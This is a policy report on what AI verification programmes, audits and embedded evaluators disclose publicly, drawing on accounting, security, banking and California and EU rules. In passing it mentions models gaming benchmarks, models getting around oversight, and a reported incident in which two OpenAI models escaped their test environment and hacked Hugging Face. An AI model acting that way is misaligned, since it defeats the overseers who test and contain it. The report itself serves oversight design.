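# Public transparency requirements for AI developers in third-party verification programmes

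## What a verification programme is and what it can make public

A verification programme is a standing arrangement in which an outside body checks an AI developer's safety or security claims, or its working practices, against stated criteria. Some programmes issue certificates to companies that apply for them. Others are audits required by law, government reviews of models before release, or arrangements in which a few outside evaluators work inside the company. In this report, "verifier" means the outside body, and "verified developer" means any company that takes part, whether or not it has passed. In ordinary speech, "verified" suggests a pass, but outsiders often learn little more than that a company was checked.

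By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published ethics principles, but the public had few ways to tell whether they followed them. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) proposed giving independent auditors privileged access to companies' private information. Much of the later demand for third-party auditing goes back to that report. They accepted that developers have fair reasons to withhold commercial secrets, personal information and details of systems that could be misused, but warned that these reasons can also lead developers to evade scrutiny.

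On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards that include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the accord leaves open who may act as an assessor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the objection is a good one because two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour, and outsiders could not tell the difference.

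### The four parties

The developer makes a claim, for example that its model will not help a novice build a biological weapon, and holds nearly all the evidence for it. The verifier tests the claim. A legislature, government agency or standards body may set the criteria, but quite often the developer does so through its own safety policy, and it can then always pass by setting them low. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors use company policies, regulations and industry best practice together.

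The fourth party is the public, which includes users, business customers, investors, insurers and legislators. They bear much of the risk but see little of the evidence. What they can learn from a certificate depends on its criteria. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), a report from NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, includes a definition of certification as an independent body's statement that a system has met criteria set in advance. A developer can release a system without a voluntary certificate, but under a licensing regime it would need the certificate first.

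In most AI verification today, the developer chooses the verifier. The central complaint of the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) is that safety claims rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce or on vendors that companies select. Older industries also have accreditation bodies, which assess the verifiers. Brundage and colleagues recommended an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors in January 2026.

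### One verification, from application to renewal

Suppose Larkfield, an invented AI developer, wants a certificate for its safeguards against biological misuse and applies to Tarn, an invented verifier. AI programmes don't have to follow ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services, but its stages would suit them well enough. IECEx's *Check List for Certification Bodies* (2014) reproduces the standard's clauses. By default, everything Tarn obtains or creates during the work is confidential under the standard, unless Larkfield publishes it, the two agree to release it or the law requires disclosure.

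Larkfield begins by naming the product and the standard it wants to meet. Tarn reviews the application, agrees the scope with Larkfield, and must decline if it lacks the competence to do the work. The public could be told at this point that Larkfield has applied and for what scope. Publishing the scope this early would let readers see whether it shrinks before the certificate appears.

Larkfield and Tarn then sign a legally enforceable agreement. Larkfield promises to give Tarn access to its documents, premises and staff, and to claim nothing beyond the scope of its certificate. They could publish the main terms, but the standard requires Tarn to make only general information available: its sources of finance, an outline of its fees, its clients' rights and duties, and its procedures for complaints and appeals.

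During the evaluation, Tarn must tell Larkfield about every nonconformity, meaning every requirement that the product fails to meet. Larkfield can fix the faults and ask for another round, or it can stop. Unless someone publishes the findings, outsiders can't tell a developer that failed, fixed the faults and passed from one that passed at the first attempt, or a developer that failed and stopped from one that never applied.

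People who took no part in the evaluation decide whether to grant the certificate. If they refuse, Tarn gives Larkfield the reasons and doesn't have to tell anyone else. If they agree, Larkfield receives a certificate with its date, scope and any expiry date. The decision and the evaluation report could both be made public at this stage. Tarn also keeps a directory of certified products, but how much of it the public can see depends on the scheme. At a minimum, Tarn must confirm on request whether a given certificate is valid.

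Many schemes then require surveillance, which means periodic rechecking. Larkfield must report any change that may affect its compliance, which for an AI company could mean almost every software update. Brundage and colleagues point out that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. If Tarn suspends, narrows or withdraws the certificate, it must correct the public information, but it could do this by deleting the entry without explaining what went wrong. When the certificate is due to expire, Larkfield can either renew it and restart the cycle or let it lapse, and that choice could also be published.

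### Five layers of disclosure

The facts along this path fall into five layers. All the disclosures in the table are invented.

| Layer | What the public learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Who takes part, for what scope, and any suspension or withdrawal | "Larkfield applied on 2 March for its model L-4, biological misuse only. Tarn certified it on 1 August and suspended the certificate on 9 November." |
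| Terms | Who chose and paid the verifier, what access it had, who may redact | "Larkfield chose Tarn and paid a fixed fee. Tarn tested L-4 for six weeks but did not see its training data. Larkfield may remove trade secrets from the report." |
| Result | What the verifier concluded | "In May, L-4 met 17 of 19 requirements." |
| Evidence | What the conclusion rests on | "Testers made 1,200 attempts to obtain prohibited laboratory instructions and succeeded in 31. The scoring guide is attached." |
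| Developer's response | What the company did about the findings | "Larkfield retrained its filter. In a repeat test on 14 July, 2 of 1,200 attempts succeeded." |

Disclosing that a developer participates reveals the least information, and other fields already keep registers of participants. Management-system certifiers accredited by UKAS, the British accreditation body, must enter every client in the CertCheck database and update the data at least every four weeks. They may hide a client's details for reasons of national security, significant risk to safety, or a government or regulatory requirement. They need UKAS's agreement to hide details for any other reason. Searching for a hidden client by name still shows that it holds a certificate and who issued it.

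ANAB, an American accreditor, discloses more of the process. Its *Management Systems Certification Bodies Directory* has separate lists for applicants, withdrawn applicants, current and past suspensions, and withdrawals. The directory covers certifiers, not the companies they certify, but an AI programme could list developers in the same way. It might meet resistance. In *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*, the German accreditation body DAkkS reminded certifiers of their strict duty of confidentiality and warned that even voluntary publication in an international database of certificates might breach accreditation law. A programme would also need to decide how long a bad mark should stay public. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditors, has been asked whether a suspension should remain visible after reinstatement.

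Readers can use the terms to judge how far to rely on a result. Developers usually grant deep access through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work, as Brundage and colleagues describe. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's safety controls and later reviews them. ISO/IEC 17065 bars certifiers from consulting for their clients, but a voluntary AI audit has no such rule unless its terms include one. The terms also include any redaction right, which lets the developer remove passages before publication. This right matters a great deal in the contracts of evaluators who work inside AI companies.

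A result may be a plain pass or fail, or it may come with a grade of confidence, such as the proposed AI Assurance Levels. In electrical safety, a bare pass carries a lot of information because engineers agree on the test, but AI verifiers have no such agreement. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it remains hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, goes further, arguing that there is no settled method for measuring the risk that humans lose control of AI systems, and that a good benchmark score may only mean that training taught the model to game the benchmark. If Cotra is right, publishing the result without the evidence does not tell outsiders much, and it gives other researchers nothing to build a better test from.

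The developer's response is easy to overlook because it comes after the verifier has finished. According to Desai, the White House accord has internal teams deal with the risks that assessors identify, while an independent board committee oversees the findings and the responses. This arrangement informs the board, but customers do not necessarily learn whether the company fixed the fault, restricted the model or decided to accept the problem.

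### Three reasons for withholding

Developers tend to put everything they hold back under the one word "confidential", which covers at least three different reasons.

The most familiar reason for withholding details is their commercial value. Larkfield may have spent a year finding a cheaper way to train its filter, and a rival could copy the method from a detailed report. Larkfield would bear that loss and is free to accept it, and the case for secrecy weakens as competitors catch up.

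Information about misuse and security is different because publishing it mostly puts people outside the company at risk. A transcript in which a tester gets past L-4's safeguards could help someone else do the same, even if it has no commercial value to competitors. Larkfield's consent would not make publication safe, but a delay might, if the company can repair the fault in the meantime.

Privacy law and contracts can also restrict what a developer publishes, even when it is willing to publish more. Larkfield's test records may contain users' conversations, staff names or material it holds under a contract with someone else. Removing the names will often be enough to allow publication.

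One passage can fall under all three headings. The reason still matters because it determines whether the remedy is to summarise the passage, delay its publication or delete a name. A reader who sees only a black bar cannot judge whether any of these would have been enough.

### Why a verifier can see a trade secret

Under US federal law, almost any business, scientific, technical or engineering information can be a trade secret if it meets the two conditions in the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021). The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have independent economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Secrecy need not be perfect, and under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined*, prosecutors do not have to prove that the secret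 never got out.

Larkfield's training method clearly fits this definition. The mere fact that it hired Tarn fits poorly, because a rival could not use that fact to make anything. A failed test is harder to classify. The result alone would embarrass Larkfield without teaching competitors much, but a full account of what failed and why might save them months of research.

Larkfield can show Tarn the method in confidence without losing trade secret protection. The Supreme Court explained in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974) that a secret keeps its status when the holder reveals it to someone else in confidence. A confidentiality agreement is evidence that Larkfield took reasonable measures to protect the secret. It also requires Tarn to keep the method secret, so an unauthorised disclosure by Tarn would count as misappropriation under the federal statute.

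Publication is irreversible. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court stated that an owner who discloses a trade secret publicly, or to people with no duty to protect it, loses the property right. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. When Congress opened such data to disclosure in 1978, Monsanto sued, arguing that the government had taken its property without compensation.

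The answer depended on when Monsanto submitted the data. Between October 1972 and September 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets that a company marked as such, so disclosing trade secrets submitted under that guarantee could amount to a taking. The Court found no taking for data submitted after the 1978 rules took effect, because Monsanto knew the conditions and chose to submit in exchange for the right to sell. A government that wants to publish verification findings therefore does well to set the disclosure rules before developers hand anything over. In a private programme, the contract has to set those rules.

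### Trusting the verifier or seeing the evidence

The trial court in the Monsanto case seemed to think that the EPA's decision to register a pesticide gave the public all the assurance it needed. Similar reasoning supports confidential verification of AI. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust, because many safety details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. A developer that expects its internal documents to become public will also show the verifier fewer of them, so a public audit with limited access may find less than a confidential one with deeper access.

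But when a check is confidential, the public has to trust the verifier instead of the developer. The EPA was at least a public agency, whereas Tarn was chosen and paid by Larkfield. If Tarn softened a finding to keep a client, the public couldn't tell from a one-line certificate. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

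Congress divided the pesticide data by kind. It opened health, safety and environmental data to qualified requesters and kept manufacturing and quality-control processes closed, unless the EPA found disclosure necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk. The Supreme Court left Congress to decide how much should be disclosed. Brundage and colleagues suggest dividing AI information by audience, with summaries or redacted reports for the public and full reports for boards, executives and sometimes regulators. A division by kind would be harder to apply to AI. For example, a complete record of how Tarn's testers got past L-4's safeguards is both the best evidence that the safeguards fail and a set of instructions for getting past them.

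## Disclosure rules in accounting, information security and bank supervision

Older industries have drawn the line between public and confidential inspection findings in different ways. The US regulator of audit firms withholds some criticisms for a year while the firm fixes them. Security auditors write a long report for the audited company's customers and a short one for the public. Bank examiners keep nearly all their findings about individual banks confidential, but the Federal Reserve publishes estimates of how each large bank would fare in a hypothetical recession.

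### Audit firms get a year to fix their faults

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after auditors had failed to stop accounting frauds at Enron and other companies. The Board inspects the firms that audit listed companies. In the Larkfield example, the Board would inspect Tarn, the verifier, but a programme could apply the same publication rules to developers.

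The Board inspects the largest audit firms every year and firms with fewer than 100 listed clients at least every three years. By law it must publish a report on each inspection. No other US regulator with inspection powers has that duty, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), and the Board posts more than 150 reports a year. Anyone can therefore see which firms take part. The terms are in the statute and the Board's rules.

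Part I of each report is public from the start. Its most serious entries, called Part I.A findings, concern audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. The report describes what the auditors failed to do but doesn't name the client. An appendix contains the firm's reply to the draft, except for passages the Board has agreed to keep confidential, as the PCAOB (2026) explained in its May report on KPMG.

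Part II contains criticisms of a firm's quality control, meaning how it trains staff, assigns partners and reviews work across all its audits. According to the PCAOB's summary, Section 104(g)(2) of the Act keeps these criticisms secret if the firm addresses them to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report's date. Suppose inspectors find that a firm lets partners skip the second review of difficult audits. PCAOB's *Remediation* says the Board will make that criticism public if the firm doesn't fix the procedure in time.

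The firm can first ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the Board, to review that decision. PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* describes a release as a narrow judgement about whether the firm made enough effort and progress on those particular criticisms during the year. The Board still uses this power, and on 1 September 2026 it expanded two older reports because quality-control problems remained after 12 months (PCAOB, 2026).

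The threat of publishing Part II works only if publication harms firms, and it does damage their reputations. *No news is bad news* (2018) looked for that damage in the audit fees of the annually inspected firms and tested whether their audit quality changed. Disclosed inspection findings also expose audit firms to lawsuits, according to research by Nathan Lundstrom, a former auditor who studies accounting, described in the University of Kansas' *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (2020). Firms therefore have good reason to fix their faults quickly, and just as much reason to persuade the regulator not to report them.

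Under the Act, a firm has 30 days to contest the draft findings with the Board, which can change them. Once the Board has issued the final report, the firm has up to 30 more days to seek SEC review before publication. All of these exchanges are confidential.

This secrecy became a problem in August 2026, when the Board published unusually good results for the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers). In the 2022 and 2023 inspections, 26% of the Big Four audits inspected had Part I.A findings. The figure fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young it fell from 37% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, or about three of the 64 audits inspected. CLS Blue Sky Blog puts the odds of random variation producing the latest overall drop at 1 in 14,000. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 rate would have been between 14% and 17%.

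The figures can't show what caused this change. The firms may have become much better at auditing, inspectors may have picked easier audits, or the Board may have struck out findings that its staff proposed. A CLS Blue Sky Blog post suggests intervention, partly because the four reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's reports all had the same date. This evidence is thin, and the post acknowledges that it is speculating. Confidentiality rules may well prevent the Board from giving an innocent explanation, if there is one. The audit committees of the firms' clients can ask what changed between the draft and final reports, because the firms are free to tell them. An AI programme could reduce this uncertainty with little effort by publishing how many findings were in the verifier's draft and how many remained after the developer commented.

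The Board's political weakness adds to the suspicion. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the Board, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the Board's members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, is a former Ernst & Young partner, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Appoints New PCAOB Chair and Board Members* (2026). But the Board is still active. In November 2026 CPA Practice Advisor (2026) reported that the Board had carried out the largest mass revocation of registrations in its history, and that the SEC had given final approval for the Board's new quality-control standard to take effect.

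AI programmes could adopt a deadline like the one in audit inspections, where quality-control criticisms stay confidential for a year and are published only if the firm hasn't resolved them. A verifier might tell a developer in confidence that nobody reads its incident reports at weekends, and publish the criticism if nothing has changed by an agreed date. The developer would then have a reason to fix the fault and less reason to hide it from the verifier. But a year is far too long for AI, because a developer could replace its model several times in that period. The report on KPMG's 2025 inspection is dated May 2026, so any unresolved quality-control criticism in it can't be published before May 2027.

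The rule would also publish exactly those faults that remain unfixed. This does little harm when the fault is poor management. But if the fault is a weakness in the biological safeguards of Larkfield's model L-4, attackers would learn where to look, so the notice would have to name the kind of fault and leave out the method. Someone must also decide whether a repair is good enough. The Board can do this over a firm's objections because Congress gave it the power. Tarn would have to negotiate for that power in its contract with Larkfield, its own client.

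### Two reports from one security examination

Companies that handle other companies' data often hire accountants to examine their security. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) maintains a set of these examinations, which its *System and Organization Controls* describes as a way to judge the risks of outsourcing. In a SOC 2 examination, an independent accountant tests a company's controls against criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The AICPA introduced SOC 2 in 2011 and last revised the guidance in the criteria in 2022, according to arc42's *SOC 2*.

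A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are well designed. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. According to the accounting firm Moss Adams, the company can share either report only with its management, current and prospective customers, the professionals who serve those customers, and regulators. A SOC 3 report covers the same subject in less detail, and the company can share it with anyone.

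Suppose a company called Larkfield promises to close a departing employee's accounts within 24 hours. Its accountants check 25 of the 140 departures between January and June and find that three people kept access to customer data for longer, one for 19 days. AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) calls for companies to remove a user's credentials when the user is no longer authorised, so the accountants record an exception, meaning a control that didn't work as described. Larkfield shows that none of the three logged in after leaving, and that they had already returned the laptops they would have needed to do so. The accountants decide that these other controls made up for the late closures and give Larkfield a clean opinion.

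| Layer | What a customer sees in the SOC 2 Type 2 report | What the public sees in the SOC 3 report |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Accountants examined Larkfield's service from January to June | The same |
| Terms | The accountants' name, the criteria and a detailed description of the system | The accountants' name, the criteria and the boundaries of the system |
| Result | A clean opinion and one exception | A clean opinion |
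| Evidence | Accountants checked 25 departures and found three late closures, the longest after 19 days | Nothing |
| Developer's response | Larkfield now closes accounts automatically and found no logins by the three former employees | Nothing |

This difference reflects the standard contents of the two reports. RSM Canada, another accounting firm, lists a description of the tests and their results as part of Type 2 reports but not SOC 3 reports. Everything in Larkfield's SOC 3 report is true, but its readers can't distinguish Larkfield from a company whose accountants found no exceptions. Customers with only a Type 1 report would also have missed the fault, because the 24-hour rule was sound as written. If the accountants had decided that nothing covered the gap, they would have qualified their opinion in both reports. Larkfield could then have withheld the SOC 3 report, because companies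 don't have to publish one.

There are decent reasons for keeping the long report from the public. A list of weak controls is useful to intruders, and a reader who doesn't know the system may mistake three late closures for a disaster. But the restriction is fairly loose, because "prospective customers" could cover a great many people, including a rival. Companies therefore commonly ask readers to sign a confidentiality agreement first.

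The arrangement suits data security because customers, who bear much of the risk, can get the evidence. AI misuse can harm people who have never dealt with the developer. Someone who catches a disease that a terrorist engineered with L-4's help was probably never Larkfield's customer, so under SOC rules they would have been entitled only to the short report. To copy this arrangement, an AI programme would need to give the long report to someone who represents those people. Regulators are already among the permitted readers of a SOC 2 report, and a programme could add independent researchers who agree to keep the details secret.

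### Why bank ratings are secret and stress tests are public

Federal agencies rate more than 8,500 banks, savings associations and credit unions under a system called CAMELS. The name stands for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and scores run from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). In July 2026, Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026) discussed the agencies' plan for the first major revision of the system since 1996 and called the ratings "highly confidential".

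The public knows which agency supervises a bank and what powers the law gives that agency. However, the Freedom of Information Act exempts examination reports from disclosure, and the agencies' own rules also restrict banks from disclosing them. At the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, confidential material includes examination reports, supervisory correspondence and information related to enforcement actions, according to Orrick's *OCC proposes to overhaul rules governing disclosure of confidential supervisory information* (2026).

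A bank generally needs approval from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) before sharing the agency's confidential information, according to Orrick's *FDIC proposes expanded sharing of confidential information without prior approval* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information*, the existing rules of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) mention possible referral for criminal prosecution. The OCC proposes to drop those references. Both agencies also propose to let banks share more information without prior approval, for example with affiliates and with service providers that sign confidentiality agreements.

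In product certification, confidentiality exists for Larkfield's benefit, so Larkfield could publish Tarn's findings whenever it liked. A bank, by contrast, can't disclose its supervisory rating, whether good or bad. If strong banks could advertise their ratings, depositors would assume that any bank that kept quiet had a bad one, and would soon work out which banks were rated weak.

Banks are especially vulnerable to the publication of bad ratings because they lend out most of what their customers deposit and can't repay everyone at once. A bad rating could start a run and destroy a bank that would otherwise have recovered. Secrecy also encourages managers to speak frankly to examiners, who need to hear about problems early. In its August 2026 proposal, the OCC (2026) weighs this communication with banks, which it considers essential to effective supervision, against public confidence and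 the transparency needed to hold the agency accountable.

Critics worry most about that last point. The banking lawyer Tahyar (2025) argued in testimony to the House of Representatives that examiners' work used to be more quantitative and so needed less accountability. Examiners now also judge management and governance, and Tahyar thinks this wider discretion has come with less transparency. A bank generally can't publicly dispute a rating it considers unfair (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Banking lawyers such as Tahyar represent banks, which would like milder supervision, but secrecy can just as easily hide supervision that is too mild. Sanneh (2026) reported renewed concern at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, that the FDIC doesn't require the case managers on its supervisory teams to rotate. If a case manager grows too friendly with a bank over the years,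 outsiders can't see the ratings that might help them notice.

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows how hard the trade-off is. A Federal Reserve review published the following month revealed that the bank had 31 unaddressed supervisory warnings when it collapsed. Shareholders and depositors had known nothing about them. Publishing the warnings earlier might have forced the managers to act, or it might only have started the run on the bank sooner.

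The Federal Reserve runs stress tests to estimate how much each large bank would lose in a severe hypothetical recession, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires it to publish a summary of the results. Publication is less dangerous here because the losses are hypothetical and every bank faces the same scenario. The results also come out together, so readers can compare banks and have no reason to wonder why an agency singled one out. A bank that does badly must generally hold more capital, so the public sees a remedy along with the weakness.

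Publishing the models behind the results is more contentious. Banks and outside economists need the models to check the Federal Reserve's estimates, but a bank could also use them to buy more of the assets for which they predict small losses. The Federal Reserve has proposed to publish comprehensive documentation of the models every year and to invite public comment. An AI verifier has the same difficulty with its test questions, since a developer could train a model on them. The verifier could give every developer the same test, publish all the results on one day and release the questions once it has stopped using them.

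### How far embedded evaluators resemble bank examiners

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give lasting, employee-like access to embedded evaluators, who work inside the company but for an outside body. He cited banking as a precedent, in a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). The following month, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and share their evidence and conclusions.

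If AI companies followed the banking precedent closely, the public would learn very little. Evaluators would report to a government agency, which would keep their findings secret, and a company would break the rules by quoting even the favourable ones. Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a non-profit evaluator now working inside the company, is more open. METR will publish its results, although Anthropic can require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

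The more serious flaw in the comparison is that bank examiners have powers that the evaluators in Amodei's proposal lack. *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), from the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, summarises a CNBC interview in which Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law expert and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, explained the difference. Examiners can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth, force changes in management and, in extreme cases, close it. The evaluators can investigate and report, but they can't stop a company from training or releasing a model. Hill said that if AI companies choose the evaluators, control what they see and can ignore them, the result looks much like an internal compliance department.

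Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and has tested unreleased models for Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed in the same report that evaluators have no veto. He thought they could still force a company to make an informed decision by documenting a risk that its own staff had missed. This is useful, but outsiders can't tell whether it has happened unless someone publishes the warning and the company's answer.

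A bank examiner can keep a finding confidential because it still has consequences for the bank. An evaluator without legal powers has to rely on publicity, or on the company's wish to avoid it, so each redaction weakens an embedded evaluator more than it would an examiner. A company that cites bank supervision to justify secrecy would be leaving out the legal powers that make confidential findings effective.

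The best argument for secrecy in banking is also weak here. News that a bank is in trouble can make the trouble worse, because depositors rush to withdraw their money. News that L-4's safeguards are poor may lose Larkfield customers, but it doesn't make the safeguards weaker as long as the report leaves out how to get past them. The argument about frankness applies more strongly to AI companies than to banks. A bank has to open its books to examiners whatever they write, whereas an AI company can end an evaluator's access. Gyges, a critic of the proposal, objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. An evaluator in that position may soften a finding to keep its access.

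Legal powers don't guarantee good supervision. Hill acknowledged that examiners have failed to prevent major collapses and that critics often accuse them afterwards of having been too close to the banks. Governments can also narrow examiners' powers. In October 2026 the FDIC's chairman defended a new rule that limits what examiners may criticise, saying it would focus supervision without weakening it, according to Law360's *FDIC's Hill Says Supervision Rule Won't Tie Examiner Hands*.

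When private criticism of a bank fails, its regulator can issue a formal order, which federal law generally requires the regulator to publish. A similar power would help embedded evaluators. Their contracts could include a weaker version, letting them announce that they raised a serious concern and that the company left it unresolved, even when the details have to stay secret.

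## Safety documents published with redactions under California and EU rules

A verification programme for AI would add to what large developers must already publish. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required them since January 2026 to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. They may black out sensitive passages if they explain why. In the European Union, most leading developers have signed a code of practice under which they send full reports to a regulator and publish summaries.

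### What SB 53 makes developers publish

California's SB 53 covers developers of "frontier" models, which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have further duties, most of which concern catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident, for example by giving expert help with a biological weapon. New York, with its RAISE Act, and Illinois have since passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

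Suppose that Larkfield is a large frontier developer. Its published framework must describe how it:

- uses national and international standards and industry best practice
- sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and tests models against them
- applies safeguards in response to the test results
- reviews the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
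- uses third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
- updates the framework, and decides when a modified model needs a new report
- protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, from theft and tampering
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- makes sure that its own staff follow these processes
- manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

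Larkfield must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so readers can see when it weakens a promise. It must also keep its promises, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Precise promises are easier to break, so Larkfield has a reason to write vague ones. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) includes how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices California still faces.

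Larkfield must publish the transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under their framework. They can put all this in a system card, the longer technical document that many developers already publish with a model.

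The statement about outside evaluators can be short. SB 53 doesn't require third-party evaluation, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes, so Larkfield could comply by reporting that nobody outside the company was involved. If it used Tarn, it wouldn't have to name Tarn, publish Tarn's conclusions or reveal what access Tarn had. An earlier draft of the bill would have required an annual independent audit from 2030, but legislators removed that duty on 2 September 2025, according to *AI Audits*, a memo written later that month.

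The public learns even less about models that a developer uses only internally. Larkfield doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it releases the model, and lending it to Tarn for evaluation doesn't count as a release. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months, but these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests that developers could turn them into public reports with little extra work by redacting the sensitive parts. Outsiders would still struggle to check these reports without access to the company's systems.

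### How the redaction clause works

SB 53 allows redactions that are necessary to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. A developer can't redact material just because it is embarrassing or because a private contract requires confidentiality. If Larkfield and Tarn had agreed to keep Tarn's findings confidential, that agreement alone wouldn't entitle Larkfield to redact them from a document it publishes under the law. Larkfield would need to show, for example, that the findings contained a trade secret or instructions that could endanger the public.

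The word "necessary" should also limit how much a developer removes. If one sentence in a paragraph explains how testers got past L-4's safeguards, public safety is a good reason to remove that sentence but not the whole paragraph.

The developer must then describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published document. A useful note might read, "We removed two sentences on how testers got past the biology filter, because they would help other people do it." If the note reads only "Redacted for public safety", readers learn the reason for the redaction but almost nothing about what is missing. The developer can shorten the explanation if a full one would cause the harm that the redaction is meant to prevent. For instance, a company with an unrepaired security hole doesn't have to announce which of its systems has it.

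SB 53 requires the developer to keep the unredacted information for five years but doesn't expressly give anyone the right to read it. The Attorney General would therefore have to rely on general legal powers, such as requesting evidence in a lawsuit.

These rules have a large gap because they apply only when a developer redacts something, and the safety results in a transparency report need only be summaries. Larkfield can leave an awkward detail out of a summary without redacting anything, and it then has nothing to describe, justify or keep. The main limit is a separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. If testers had beaten the safeguards half the time, Larkfield couldn't safely call the safeguards strong, but it could probably leave out how the test worked.

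*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy in which OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing and its reasons for releasing a model, but reserves the right to redact or summarise results and safeguards to protect "intellectual property or safety". Intellectual property is broader than trade secrets, since it includes patents and copyright. If OpenAI redacted a document that it published under SB 53, the redaction would have to fit the statute's narrower grounds, but OpenAI would not have to give any grounds for writing a shorter summary instead.

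SB 53 didn't cover a hack by two OpenAI models in the summer of 2026, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI confirmed in July that the models had left their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai). The statute covers an incident in which nobody is hurt only if it causes catastrophic damage, or if a model deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

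Developers must report qualifying incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but these reports are exempt from the public records law. From January 2027, the Office will produce an annual report with anonymised totals, so readers will see that incidents happened but not which developers had them.

### What the EU regulator receives and what the public receives

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as serious dangers to public health or safety. They can comply by following the safety and security chapter of Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI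 has signed only the safety chapter. Meta hasn't signed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, and must show compliance another way. The list is public but records only who has signed.

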